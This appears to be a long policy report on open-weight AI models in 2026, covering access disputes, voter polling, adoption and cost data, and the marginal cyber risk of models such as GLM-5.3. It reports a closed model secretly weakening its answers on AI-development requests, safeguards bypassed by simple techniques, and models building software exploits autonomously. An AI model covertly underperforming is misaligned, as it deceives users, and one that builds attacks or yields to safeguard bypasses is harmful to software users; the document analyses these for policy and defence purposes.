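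Members thought little would be lost if enforcement failed. They argued that criminals will exist with or without open models, and that a ban would push downloads from trusted websites to anonymous file-sharing, where files might contain malicious code. The first point doesn't address marginal risk, since a new tool can make existing criminals more effective.

A government can't recall copies of a published model, but it can still act. The makers of fake nudes lost websites and payment services even though the models stayed in circulation. A government can also restrict the next model before anyone publishes it, and because models improve quickly, that model may matter more than those already released.

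### When Meta closed Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026. Anyone could use it for free in Meta's app, but only selected partners could build software on it, through a private preview. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it more restricted than the paid models of Meta's rivals. A Meta spokesperson, asked whether there would be more Llama models, told VentureBeat only that the existing ones would remain available.

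In the blog post *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto*, the developer Bender (2026) complained that Meta had posed as "the champion of democratic AI access" and then shut developers out. He suspected that Meta had used free models to weaken OpenAI and now wanted a protected business of its own, which would mean that Zuckerberg's 2024 essay "wasn't wrong — it was just temporary". He also offered a kinder possible explanation, that the failure of Llama 4 had made Meta wary of publishing unfinished work.

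Others were more patient. In July, the software engineer Addy Osmani wrote in *Notes on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1* that for many people the change had "landed as a loss". He thought the decision was defensible given the competitive, safety and regulatory pressures on Meta, but asked for a slightly weaker open model alongside the closed one. Meta did roughly that when it published Muse Glimmer in August and Muse Spark Open in October.

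Meta had said on the day it launched Muse Spark that it hoped to open later versions, so the critics may not deserve the credit. In August, Fortune suggested two other motives: regaining momentum against OpenAI and Anthropic, and reassuring investors. Zuckerberg's earlier promises did shape the complaint, because critics could quote them back at him, which they couldn't do to a company that had never promised open weights.

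### Two disputes over Claude

Anthropic, which keeps its model weights private, faced two disputes over access in June 2026. Both involved Claude Fable 5, its new general model, and the second also involved Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it disclosed in the technical documentation that the model would give less effective help with requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. OpenAI had annoyed researchers in 2019 by holding back GPT-2, but they knew it was being withheld. A researcher using Fable 5 could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could give.

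After an outcry over hidden limits on its model, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". It had hidden the limits to release the model sooner and block fewer legitimate requests by mistake. Users can probe a visible limit to find ways around it, so a visible limit has to be sturdier and takes longer to build. Anthropic now sends the affected requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user each time. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought it "would be a whole lot better" if the company dropped the restriction, which it has kept. Hidden changes had also worried members of r/LocalLLaMA, one of whom had written, "I want to know that the llm isn't augmented behind the API".

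On 12 June, a day after Willison's post, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreign employees of American companies and security specialists in allied countries. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later. The government allowed selected American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the remaining restrictions four days later. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, and Anthropic began arranging wider access to Mythos 5, including for partners abroad.

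This time the appeal to equal access was more about countries than individuals. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warned that talk of a scheme for trusted allies would add to fears of a gap "between countries with access and those without". The European Union had been offered Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days.

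The government restored access, but customers had seen how quickly they could lose it. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) reported that businesses, especially in Europe, now doubted whether they could rely on American closed models for anything essential, and that many more American companies were discussing open ones. It gives no figures, and discussing open models is easier than switching to them. The strongest open models were Chinese, and companies feared that using one would hurt their reputations or that Washington might ban it. They were interested in open weights mostly because they wanted a dependable supplier, much as the forum members did when ChatGPT's updates broke their work.

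### Objections to open release

Open releases have also drawn protests. On 29 September 2023, about ten weeks after Meta released Llama 2, a small group led by the activist Holly Elmore demonstrated outside Meta's San Francisco office. They called publishing weights "irreversible proliferation" and wanted Meta to stop. They agreed with r/LocalLLaMA that nobody can take back a released model, but they saw this as the reason to keep weights private. Meta continued to publish weights, releasing Llama 3 the following April.

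Researchers and officials raised similar objections. Björkegren quotes David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, calling open-source AI "uniquely dangerous", and notes that proposals to prohibit the release of sufficiently powerful models circulated around the 2024 AI summit in South Korea. Björkegren also cites a 2025 poll on the website YouCongress in which AI experts split even over banning future open-source models that could be used to create weapons of mass destruction. Some participants at a workshop described in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) treated openness as mandatory, while others wanted conditions on it.

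### What voters say

Most of the polling on open release comes from the AI Policy Institute, which according to TIME advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. The institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* and *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* report some results on access to AI from a survey that YouGov conducted in September 2023. Later questions appear in its *AIPI Survey*, probably conducted in 2024, and *AIPI Toplines* (2025).

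| Date and sample | Choice offered | For openness or wide benefits | For restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–6 September 2023, 1,118 voters | Support or oppose open-sourcing powerful models | 23% | 47% |
| The same survey | Benefits of AI for everyone, or keeping it from bad actors | 22% | 65% |
| 3 May, probably 2024, 1,053 people | Whether to open-source powerful models, with arguments on both sides | 15% | 56% |
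| The same survey | Benefits of AI for everyone, or keeping dangerous models from bad actors | 19% | 66% |
| 19–21 January 2025, 1,228 people | Freedom to innovate and bring benefits to the public, or keeping powerful models from America's enemies | 27% | 52% |

Respondents to the May survey read the argument that open-sourcing powerful models "democratizes AI" by spreading its power and benefits among the masses instead of a few entities. They also read that bad actors could use the models to build biological weapons and spread propaganda. Republicans were the most opposed to open-sourcing, by 74% to 5%, while Democrats opposed it by 48% to 25%. Overall, 29% did not know.

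These polls probably reflect a real preference for caution, since the restrictive option won each time by a wide margin, but the wording helped that option. The institute described open-source models as ones whose code is public, without mentioning weights, and named no actual model. A respondent who pictured a weapon-building machine might feel differently about an actual model such as Muse Glimmer. The samples were also online panels, and the institute had a stake in the results.

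None of these questions offered a middle option, such as releasing a model once independent testers had found it safe, and people's answers depend heavily on the alternative they are given. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It found that 57% would ban local data centres if the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38% would if the alternative was data centres with safety rules.

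In the same survey, 59% to 78% of respondents supported government oversight of advanced AI across eight differently worded questions, none of which was about downloadable models. A larger majority, 86%, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Taken literally, that requirement rules out open weights for those systems, because their developer could not switch off other people's copies. Respondents did not have to consider that consequence, so the result can't show how many would accept it.

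### Does the argument change anyone's mind?

There appears to be no published experiment on how the reasons given for releasing an open-weight model affect support for its release. A researcher could describe the same model to everyone and randomly assign people to read an argument for release about wide access, safety or rivalry with China, or no argument. Any large difference in support between the groups would then come from the arguments.

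The nearest evidence on public reaction comes from polls that varied their questions. Robertson (2024), in *What voters want on AI from Trump*, reported a July 2024 survey of nearly 1,000 people. Respondents preferred keeping Americans safe from AI to staying ahead of China by 15 points. They preferred secure models that would keep AI from China to less secure ones that might protect free speech by 43 points. Robertson concluded that few people share the free-speech case for open models. But the two questions offered different choices, so the difference between the margins does not measure the effect of mentioning free speech.

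The AI Policy Institute's own results are also hard to compare, because the wording changed between surveys. The margin for restriction fell from 47 points in the May survey to 25 in January 2025, but the institute had replaced "dangerous models" with "powerful AI models", bad actors with America's enemies, and benefits for everyone with developers' freedom to innovate. Opinion might also have changed in the meantime.

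Appeals to rivalry with China have not turned voters against regulation in general. In a March 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters, Napolitan News Service (2026) found that 43% saw light regulation as the bigger risk, while 33% worried more that strict rules might let a country like China take the lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April a majority preferred stricter rules even if the US fell behind. Neither question was about open weights. Rivalry with China is a reason to keep American models out of Chinese hands, but companies also use it as a reason to publish them, as Nvidia does in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

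In the May survey, only 15% of respondents favoured open-sourcing after reading the democratization argument beside the main objection. The argument can't have won over more than that 15%, and some of them must have held that view already. It might still have moved others from opposition to uncertainty, or worked better on people who had not just read about biological weapons.

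## Who benefits from open-weight models today?

Respondents to the AI Policy Institute's polls weighed the benefits of open models against the dangers without knowing how large either was. The benefits are still hard to measure, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that few studies have examined the economic effects of advanced open-weight models. Most of the evidence is about who uses the models and how often, which is easier to measure.

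### What developers use

In May 2026 Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI features to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were most popular in Greater China and East Asia, at 89% each, and Mozilla reports that closed models were ahead only in South America and Western Europe.

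Of the developers who used open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. Among the 954 professional developers in the sample, the rate for closed models rose from 54% at companies with up to 50 employees to 73% at those with more than 1,000, while the rate for open models stayed between 53% and 57% across company sizes.

SlashData argues that a lack of money or expertise can't explain this, because large companies have more of both and should then do better with open models too. It blames a lack of tools for hosting, updating and monitoring the models. That is plausible, but large companies may also want a supplier they can sue, and a downloaded model comes with no contract, however good the tools are.

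The difficulties developers reported most often with open models were the cost of infrastructure or computing (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and the complexity of deployment (23%). Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough, and 12% had no major difficulties.

Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, has an interest in these results and promoted the report under the heading "Be owners, not renters". It did publish the gap in production rates, which weakens its case. The sample is a larger problem because it includes only people already building AI into software, so the 79% does not describe programmers in general, let alone the public.

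### Price and quality

In its September edition, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, at 60% of the price. The open Kimi K3 was two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and cost 30% as much per token.

Kimi K3 costs more to use than its price per token suggests, because it writes more tokens to reach an answer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank, compares the cost of running each model through all of the index's tests.

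| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of all the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6 | $640 |

By this measure Kimi K3 cost 43% as much as Fable 5, but it was the slowest of the five. Grok 4.5, which is closed, and GLM-5.2, which is open, were somewhat weaker but far cheaper, so a customer looking for a bargain doesn't necessarily need an open model.

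The three-point gap in quality between the best closed model and the best open one grew to 12 points in October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index. Tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train their models on, make up 60% of the new score. Even the 12-point figure understates the gap, because the open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was not yet available to download. The best models that people could already download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Anthropic's small model, Haiku 5.5, scored 36.

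Some developers of open models may have tuned them to the public tests. The new index also gives more weight to long agentic tasks, and closed models were already ahead on many of these. Either way, open models now look like a good choice for routine work but a poor one for people who need the best model available.

Open models have one lasting advantage on price. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August, but any company with enough chips can host DeepSeek's published weights and undercut it. When the price of a closed model rises, its customers can only pay the new price or switch to another model.

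### What passes through OpenRouter

Few AI companies publish their traffic, so researchers rely heavily on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026 and 23% in one week of July. Their traffic on OpenRouter nearly tripled over those months, but traffic to other models grew much faster. The remaining 77% in July includes closed models from smaller companies. Mozilla reports that in August, eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

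*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter accounts for just under 1% of all spending on running language models. Its traffic also leans towards models that people can't easily get elsewhere, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). For example, a company that only uses Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic and never appear in OpenRouter's figures.

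Tokens also differ in value. *State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, finds that developers pay for closed models when a task is very important and use open ones for large volumes of less valuable work. The first edition of Mozilla's report, in July, estimated that open models handled about a third of AI use and earned 4% of the revenue. Mozilla regrets this as a loss for the people who build open models, but it is partly good for customers, who save money.

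### Who makes the models people download

Longpre and colleagues studied Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine researchers work for Hugging Face, which gave them more precise data than the company publishes. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped rarely used models, which left 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. Software that nobody has updated keeps downloading old models automatically, so for most comparisons they counted only downloads in a model's first year.

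Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads of open-weight models. Then Stable Diffusion came out, and thousands of people began to publish their own variations. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17% to 39%. Among models created in the year to August 2025, individuals accounted for 34% of downloads, international and online groups 24%, China 17% and the United States 16%. The most popular model, DeepSeek R1, had 2.8%.

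These figures make the field look more equal than it is. Many people now modify language models, and the figures credit each download to whoever uploaded the file, even if it is a modified version of another company's model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) instead tracks about 1,500 main language models, leaving out image generators and most small adaptations. These models had 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, of which Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion, American ones for 723 million and European ones for 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million, or 46% of the total, and 69% of the new adaptations uploaded in February 2026 started from a Qwen model.

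Most downloads are also of small models. About three quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report* are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues found that the average downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but half of all downloads in 2025 were still of models with 406 million or fewer. Models that small can't hold a good conversation, and people use many of them to sort text or label images.

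Neither study can count users. A programmer's automatic tests may download the same small model every day, while a company may download a large one once and serve a million customers with it. Lambert and Brand say that these problems affect particular models but that other measures of use show the same trends.

Scientists leave better records because they have to name the model they used. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles with software that distinguishes papers that use a model from those that only mention one. Of the 16,125 papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of models, 44% used an open-weight family, and half of those used Qwen. Use of Meta's Llama and France's Mistral fell. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote about a quarter of the 2026 papers but accounted for 44% of the growth in open-weight use since 2023,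 so Dunivin warns against reading the trend as a general move towards open science. Scientists benefit from open weights, but many seem to choose Qwen because it is good, cheap and familiar.

### How much money open models save

The best-known estimate, by the economists Nagle and Yue, is that customers could save $24.8 billion a year by switching from closed to open models. Nagle, who also worked on the $8.8 trillion estimate for open-source software, is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open source. The two looked at OpenRouter in 2025, when closed models handled about 80% of the tokens at roughly six times the price of open ones. They identified customers who used a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored better on standard tests. Those customers would have saved between $104 million and $146 million on OpenRouter that year by switching. Nagle and Yue then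 assumed that customers everywhere behave the same way and scaled the savings up to a $35.1 billion market.

The $24.8 billion is money that customers could have saved but didn't. Nagle and Yue also estimated how much open models were already saving customers by calculating how much more the existing users of open models would have paid for closed ones. These savings came to between $350 million and $1.23 billion, or about 1% to 3.5% of the market.

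Both numbers are uncertain, since they are extrapolated from less than 1% of spending and based on the assumption that models with equal test scores are equivalent. Customers may have good reasons to pay more for one model, such as its reliability or the trouble of rewriting software around a new one. The smaller number probably understates the benefit today, because it leaves out people who run models on their own computers and companies that retrain them, and because open models' share of use on OpenRouter has grown a lot since that estimate. A single firm can save a substantial amount. According to Taboga, the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

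To look for the effects of open models, Björkegren measured how yields on long-term US government bonds changed around 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed. A bond's yield is the annual return an investor gets at its current price. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point for the typical closed model and rose by about the same amount for the typical open one. How good a model was, and whether it was Chinese, made no clear difference.

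In theory, interest rates rise when people expect to be much richer in the future, since they then have less reason to save. The result may therefore mean that investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely. But yields could also have risen because investors expected many companies to borrow for their own AI systems, or because open releases happened to come when rates were already rising. In some of Björkegren's tests, the increase around open releases was hard to distinguish from the existing trend. The study suggests that investors see the two kinds of release differently, but it doesn't show who gains from either.

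### What it costs to run one yourself

Users can get an open model's weights for free but still have to pay for a computer to run them. The main constraint is memory. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per weight, so it fits on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. The version of Llama that ran on laptops in 2023 was compressed by the same amount. The table compares some options in autumn 2026.

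| Option | What it needs | US price |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B, a laptop-sized model | A laptop with about 32 GB of memory | Electricity only, for someone who owns one |
| Mid-sized open models | A desktop with 128 GB | $3,500 to $7,900 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, among the best open models | An Apple Mac Studio with 256 GB | At least $12,300 |
| Kimi K3, one of the largest open models | At least 16 data-centre chips | Probably over $400,000 |
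| A closed model, by subscription | Any phone or computer | $20 to $200 a month |

Tom's Hardware tested a $12,300 Mac Studio with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and reported that buyers had to wait 13 to 15 weeks for delivery (*Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio*). The same money would pay for a $200-a-month subscription to Claude or ChatGPT for five years, or a $20-a-month one for fifty (Ackerman, *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, 2026). The subscriber would also have a better model. Voltgrid News lists the prices of 128-gigabyte machines in *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026).

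Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more specialized chips, though *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes how one user ran it on 16. Published prices for such chips are hard to find, so the table's $400,000 figure is based on a Hugging Face forum post, *Will there be an official system requirements report?*, which implies that an older type costs $25,000 to $40,000 per chip. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, $400,000 would buy about 27 billion tokens.

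Renting an open model by the token is usually cheaper than buying a computer to run it. Sunk Cost's *How long until local AI pays for itself?*, an online calculator, estimates that a 64-gigabyte Mac Studio running Qwen 3.8 27B would take 43.6 years to pay for itself compared with using a hosted copy of the same model. The payback time depends on how many tokens the owner uses each day, and it would be much shorter for a business that keeps its machine busy all the time.

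The hardware for running AI models at home nearly doubled in price in 2026, while hosted models stayed the same price or got cheaper, according to Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026). The article attributes the increase to data centres buying up the same memory chips. People who want to depend less on the big AI companies are therefore competing with them for parts.

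People who buy the hardware anyway often want privacy. The software firm OpenFaaS bought four of Nvidia's DGX Spark computers in 2026 to run larger open models for its team. Ellis (2026) points out in *How and Why We Bought 4x DGX Sparks* that a provider may keep what customers type into a hosted model for up to 30 days, even if they opt out of training. He found the second pair of machines "painful and hard to justify", although they let the firm run models that don't fit on any consumer graphics card. Four comparable machines would cost between $24,000 and $32,000 at November's prices.

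### Who can use the weights directly

Anyone with some technical confidence and a good computer can run a laptop-sized model. Larger models are practical for universities, companies with their own engineers, and a few enthusiasts with money to spare. Taboga describes an "important but small subset" of AI buyers that can turn published weights into a working service, since this also requires chips, machine-learning staff and ways to test and monitor the result. The organizations with the most reason to run their own service handle secret data, have a very large and steady volume of work, or need to adapt a model to an unusual task.

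Everyone else relies on intermediaries, even when the model is open. Hosting companies run it, software firms build products on it, and volunteers convert it into formats that suit home computers. Three groups that mainly do this conversion, the largest being lmstudio-community, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. So even people who run models at home often depend on somebody else's version of the file, and most of them get it from Hugging Face, which Nvidia has acquired.

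Customers of these intermediaries benefit mainly through lower prices and a wider choice of suppliers, often without knowing which model they are using. These benefits may not give them any power, and they can still lose service, as customers of closed models can. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers for a time after launching Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them.

### People whom closed services do not reach

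The average user gains little from having the weights, but some people can't use a closed service at all, or can't use one safely. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein argues that open models matter to dissidents partly for privacy and partly because closed models generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. The card requirement applies more to paid versions than to free ones, but OpenAI doesn't offer even the free version of ChatGPT in Iran or China.

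Over the past year the Human Rights Foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists, including Srdja Popovic of Serbia and Leopoldo López of Venezuela. Gladstein says activists have made online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and a way to send messages when the internet is down. He does not say that they made these with models running on their own computers. He calls local AI the "holy grail" but says it is still at an early stage. He also says that models small enough to run on a phone are too weak for these assistants, so some of this work probably relied on other people's servers.

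There appears to be no independent count of dissidents who run AI locally, and they have good reason not to answer surveys. The danger he describes is real, since AI companies do hand over some users' data to governments. But police can also seize a laptop. He overstates how freely people can get the weights when he writes that "no one can stop you" from downloading them. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023. People there can get many of the same files from ModelScope, a Chinese site, where the government can more easily see who downloads them.

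Small languages are another case. Mozilla's report opens with Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In 2018, Te Hiku persuaded about 2,500 people to record some 300 hours of speech in ten days. It later trained its models with a free Nvidia toolkit, and Nvidia reported in 2024 that the models transcribed Māori with 92% accuracy. Nvidia had an interest in a good result, but Te Hiku's success in a language that large companies had neglected is not in serious dispute.

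Te Hiku is not a good example of the benefits of giving a model away, however. Its licence keeps the recordings under the control of the communities that gave them. In January 2023 its staff objected to Whisper, a speech model that anyone could download, because OpenAI had trained it partly on Māori recordings without asking speakers of the language. Open tools helped Te Hiku, but it wanted the right to decide who could use its community's speech. In Seger and colleagues' terms, it cared more about democratic governance than about access.

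In September 2025, Switzerland's public universities released Apertus, a fully open language model trained on a public supercomputer, together with its data and code. Its languages include Romansh, which only about 60,000 people speak. Others can use the model to build tools for such languages, though it is too early to say how many speakers have benefited.

The evidence of benefit is strongest for offline use. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without any signal. The best-known app for this is Nuru, which researchers at Penn State University and the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture developed from a small image-recognition model that Google had published. In a 2020 study in *Frontiers in Plant Science*, Nuru identified diseases correctly 65% of the time from a single leaf, compared with 40% to 58% for government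 farm advisers and 18% to 31% for farmers. Using six leaves from each plant raised the app's accuracy to 74% to 88%. Several members of the study team had helped to build Nuru, so the test was not fully independent. Better diagnosis also does not guarantee a better harvest.

Nuru needs only a phone because it does one narrow job. The farmers didn't have to download or adapt a model, since a university team had done that and given them a free app.

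## What harm do open-weight models add today?

Nuru identifies cassava diseases and does little else, so few people worry about giving it away. General models that write software raise more concern, because the skills needed to repair a program also help someone break into it. In 2026 Chinese companies published the weights of several models that are good at both tasks. Whether these releases have made the world more dangerous depends partly on what criminals could already do without them.

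### Counting only the added harm

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes a way to estimate marginal risk. Its 25 authors included academics, such as Narayanan, and staff of Hugging Face, Meta and EleutherAI, which all publish open models. The method comes from computer security, where defenders start by listing who might attack and how. The table follows one of the paper's examples, in which attackers use a model to search software for flaws.

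| Step | What the analyst asks | Their answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states search for flaws automatically |
| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | A good deal, since attackers already had free tools such as Metasploit and need only one flaw |
| Existing defences | What already protects people? | Layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws |
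| Added risk | What do open models change? | No known case of an attacker succeeding with one |
| Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt, and at what cost? | Yes, by running the same tools on systems they know better than the attacker does |
| Uncertainty | What does the answer take for granted? | That defenders keep the better tools and actually use them |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for this threat but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the steps and found six incomplete. For example, a study may show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, but the model adds little risk if the same information is on the web. They noted that an incomplete study could still be right about the danger. In 2024, there was therefore little evidence either that open models added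 harm or that they were safe.

The answer also depends on which model a new release is compared with. A developer who compares it with the best model people can already download will usually find a small difference, as OpenAI did with the last version of GPT-2. But the small increases in harm from several releases can add up to a large one.

### How well open models attack computers

Britain's AI Security Institute gave two Chinese open-weight models the same tests it had given closed ones, and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The stronger of the two was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released in June 2026. The tests included 70 short exercises, ranging from tasks for a data analyst to tasks for someone with ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released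 four months earlier, at every level of difficulty.

The institute also runs simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier, and cost an estimated $46 a run, compared with $85 for the older model. Nobody defends these networks and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so it would do worse against a well-run company. But the testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

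CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 in July. Its full assessment placed GLM-5.2 well behind the strongest closed American models. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had rated it level with leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), but they had tested it on investigating incidents and finding flaws, not on carrying out attacks.

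That summer, open models were still weakest at building attacks. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K3 better at this than GLM-5.2. But in 41 tasks K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most severe outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

### GLM-5.3

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed that gap. Zhipu announced it in August and at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company held back the weights for two weeks of extra safety testing, then published them.

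In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, though they granted that defenders could use the model too.

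Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in this conclusion, so it helps that others have tested GLM-5.3. In the table of four results below, Zhipu's own figures come from Baptista and Chen of Reuters, and the rest come from AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

| Tester | What the model had to do | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
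|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Find flaws in code and confirm them | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Zhipu | Turn known flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Anthropic | Build working attacks on software flaws | 12% of attempts | Mythos: 14% |
| Irregular, a security research firm | Complete attacks with many stages | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |

GLM-5.3 matches the best closed model at finding flaws, a skill defenders need as much as attackers do, but falls well behind in long attacks. The two models look closer on Anthropic's test than on Zhipu's own test of attacks. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks and reproduced code from memory after being told not to, which could inflate its scores on some tests. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was about four months behind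 leading American systems. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

According to *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here* (Knight, 2026), Zhipu acknowledged at the launch that the same skills could serve attackers and defenders, and argued for wide access to cyber-defence tools. Stronger safeguards would not have solved the problem, because people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The model's ability therefore matters more than how often a test got past the safeguards.

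### An attack for a thousand dollars

The most realistic test so far concerns Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. When its maker, Mozilla, fixes a flaw, the fix appears in the public code before the new version reaches users. Anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix can attack users until they update. Criminals have long known this, and in the studies from the 2000s, attacks on previously unknown flaws already jumped after a fix. But working out a flaw from its fix used to take a skilled person a lot of time.

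Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this alone in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They and four colleagues at the research group Epoch AI imitated an unsophisticated hacker who had only the information available when each version came out. They gave the model up to 48 hours. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No company hosting the model, including Zhipu, stopped them.

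That price excludes the preparation. Ament and colleagues, who were skilled at this work, spent more than $100,000 on Firefox altogether, much of it on setting up a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome and never broke in. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a separate flaw that Mozilla hadn't known about. Ament and colleagues reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in the version of 27 October, which should make the next attack harder.

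When assessed with the six steps, this threat looks worse than the one Kapoor and colleagues examined in 2024. The attacker can be a small criminal group, and open-weight models greatly reduce the skill and time it needs. The existing defences are the browser's own protections, which held in Chrome, and weekly updates. Improving them is comparatively easy, since developers can keep repairs private until they are ready to release them, or release them sooner. It remains uncertain how many criminals will attempt such attacks. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 also leaves that question open.

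### What criminals have done

Criminals had open models long before GLM-5.3. In 2023 someone sold a chatbot called WormGPT on hacking forums and said it was built on EleutherAI's 6-billion-parameter model. WormGPT wrote fluent fraudulent e-mails. Two years later the security company Cato Networks examined newer services sold under the same name and found that one ran on an open-weight model from Mistral and another on Grok, which is closed. In August 2025 the security company ESET reported finding ransomware that used OpenAI's gpt-oss to write its own code, but it turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

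The most serious documented cases involve closed models. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an attack on about 30 organizations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. So closing a model does not keep criminals from using it, and Kapoor and colleagues were right to warn against treating closed models as safe by default.

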